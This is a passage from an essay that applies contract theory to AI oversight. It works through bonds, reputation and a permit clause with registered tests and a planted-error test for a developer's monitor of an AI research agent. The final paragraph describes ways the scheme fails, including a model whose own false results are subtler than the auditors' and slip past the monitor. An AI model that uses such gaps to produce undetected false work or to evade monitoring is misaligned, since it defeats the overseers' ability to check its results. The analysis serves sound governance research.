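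A developer and an auditor could use a similar procedure. The developer would state whether debate training worked, and the auditor could challenge the statement. After a challenge, the developer would have to choose whether to accept a deal that is attractive only if the technique works, such as permission to run the agent in exchange for unlimited liability for its errors.

Aghion and colleagues show that very small doubts about the facts can defeat the mechanism. Suppose the seller's information suggests a value of 14, but the buyer says 10. A seller who expects buyers to be honest and better informed will conclude that this information was wrong and will not challenge, so a buyer who knows this can lie. Aghion and colleagues also prove that arbitrarily small doubts can create an additional, undesirable equilibrium in other multi-stage mechanisms designed for the kinds of goals common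 in contract theory.

This problem is serious for AI because the auditor usually knows less than the developer, and an auditor with weak evidence of failure might defer to a confident denial. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, a 2016 Bank of England working paper, responds by considering a narrower set of doubts, because people typically know their own preferences better than others do. That assumption is reasonable for a buyer's valuation of a good, but it helps less with debate training, where the dispute is about how a model behaves and the developer may also be unsure.

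*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* argues, more optimistically, that parties who cannot describe future events can still specify the possible payoffs in advance and fill in the physical details later. A developer and a regulator could agree today on a response to each level of expected harm without predicting how debate training might fail. However, the argument assumes no renegotiation, and the parties would still need a way to establish the level of harm later.

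### Repeated dealing

A developer may keep an unenforceable promise because it wants to preserve a valuable relationship. According to Halac (2012), an informal agreement is self-enforcing if both parties would rather honour it than break it and end the relationship. The value of the relationship limits what each party can credibly promise.

Suppose a regulator's trust is worth $300 million a year to a developer because it speeds up approvals. If the developer discounts future income at 10 percent a year and expects the relationship to last indefinitely, that trust is worth $3 billion today. With a 0.4 chance of detection, concealing a failure has an expected loss of $1.2 billion, which is less than a gain of $2 billion. To offset that gain, the relationship would have to be worth $500 million a year, or $5 billion today, the same amount as the bond.

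Reputation therefore works like a bond without a deposit, but its value can fall when the developer most needs restraint. If the developer expected the relationship to last only five more years, $500 million a year would be worth just $1.9 billion today. A company that believed it was about to gain a decisive lead might care even less about future approvals. Halac also considers parties with incomplete information about the value of their relationship. A regulator in that position could not tell whether the developer had enough to lose.

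### A clause made of checkable facts

The following clause for the debate example combines a success-released fallback with registered tests, a deadline and a bond, without referring to whether debate training works.

> The agent copy may run only under a permit from an outside audit body. Each permit expires after 90 days, whether or not anyone has found a fault. The audit body issues a permit only if three conditions are met: (1) the developer has registered every safety test before starting it and has filed all the results; (2) the audit body has given the developer's monitor 200 new research results, 100 deliberately false and 100 sound, and the monitor has flagged at least 90 of the false ones and at most 10 of the sound ones; and (3) the developer has $5 billion on deposit with the regulator. If a permit expires without a replacement, the data centre operator cuts power to the agent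 copy within one hour. The oracle copy may then answer only questions whose answers staff can check. All the agent's results stay in quarantine until the audit body issues the next permit. The developer forfeits the deposit if power records show that the agent ran without a permit, or if computer logs show a test missing from the register. These terms remain in force during any dispute.

An outsider can establish each of these facts from a date, a count, a bank balance or a log. The audit body knows which results are false because it wrote them. If each detection is independent, a monitor that catches 80 percent of false results has less than a 1 percent chance of catching at least 90 out of 100, while one that catches 95 percent has about a 99 percent chance. The limit on false alarms stops the developer from passing with a monitor that flags everything.

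The deposit must be large enough to deter the breach that is harder to detect. An agent running without a permit uses a lot of power, so the chance of detection might be 0.9, and a deposit of about $2.2 billion would deter a breach that gains $2 billion. A hidden test is easier to disguise as ordinary research. If the chance of detecting it is 0.4, deterring a breach with the same gain requires the full $5 billion.

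The clause would still miss some failures. A researcher who becomes suspicious while reading transcripts has not run a test, so the developer would have nothing to register. The monitor might also catch the auditors' errors but miss the model's own, which could be subtler than any the auditors know how to write. During one permit the agent could complete 180 twelve-hour runs, equivalent to about three and a half to seven years of a researcher's work. If the monitor then passed its test, the audit body would renew the permit, and the model's false results would leave quarantine along with the sound ones.
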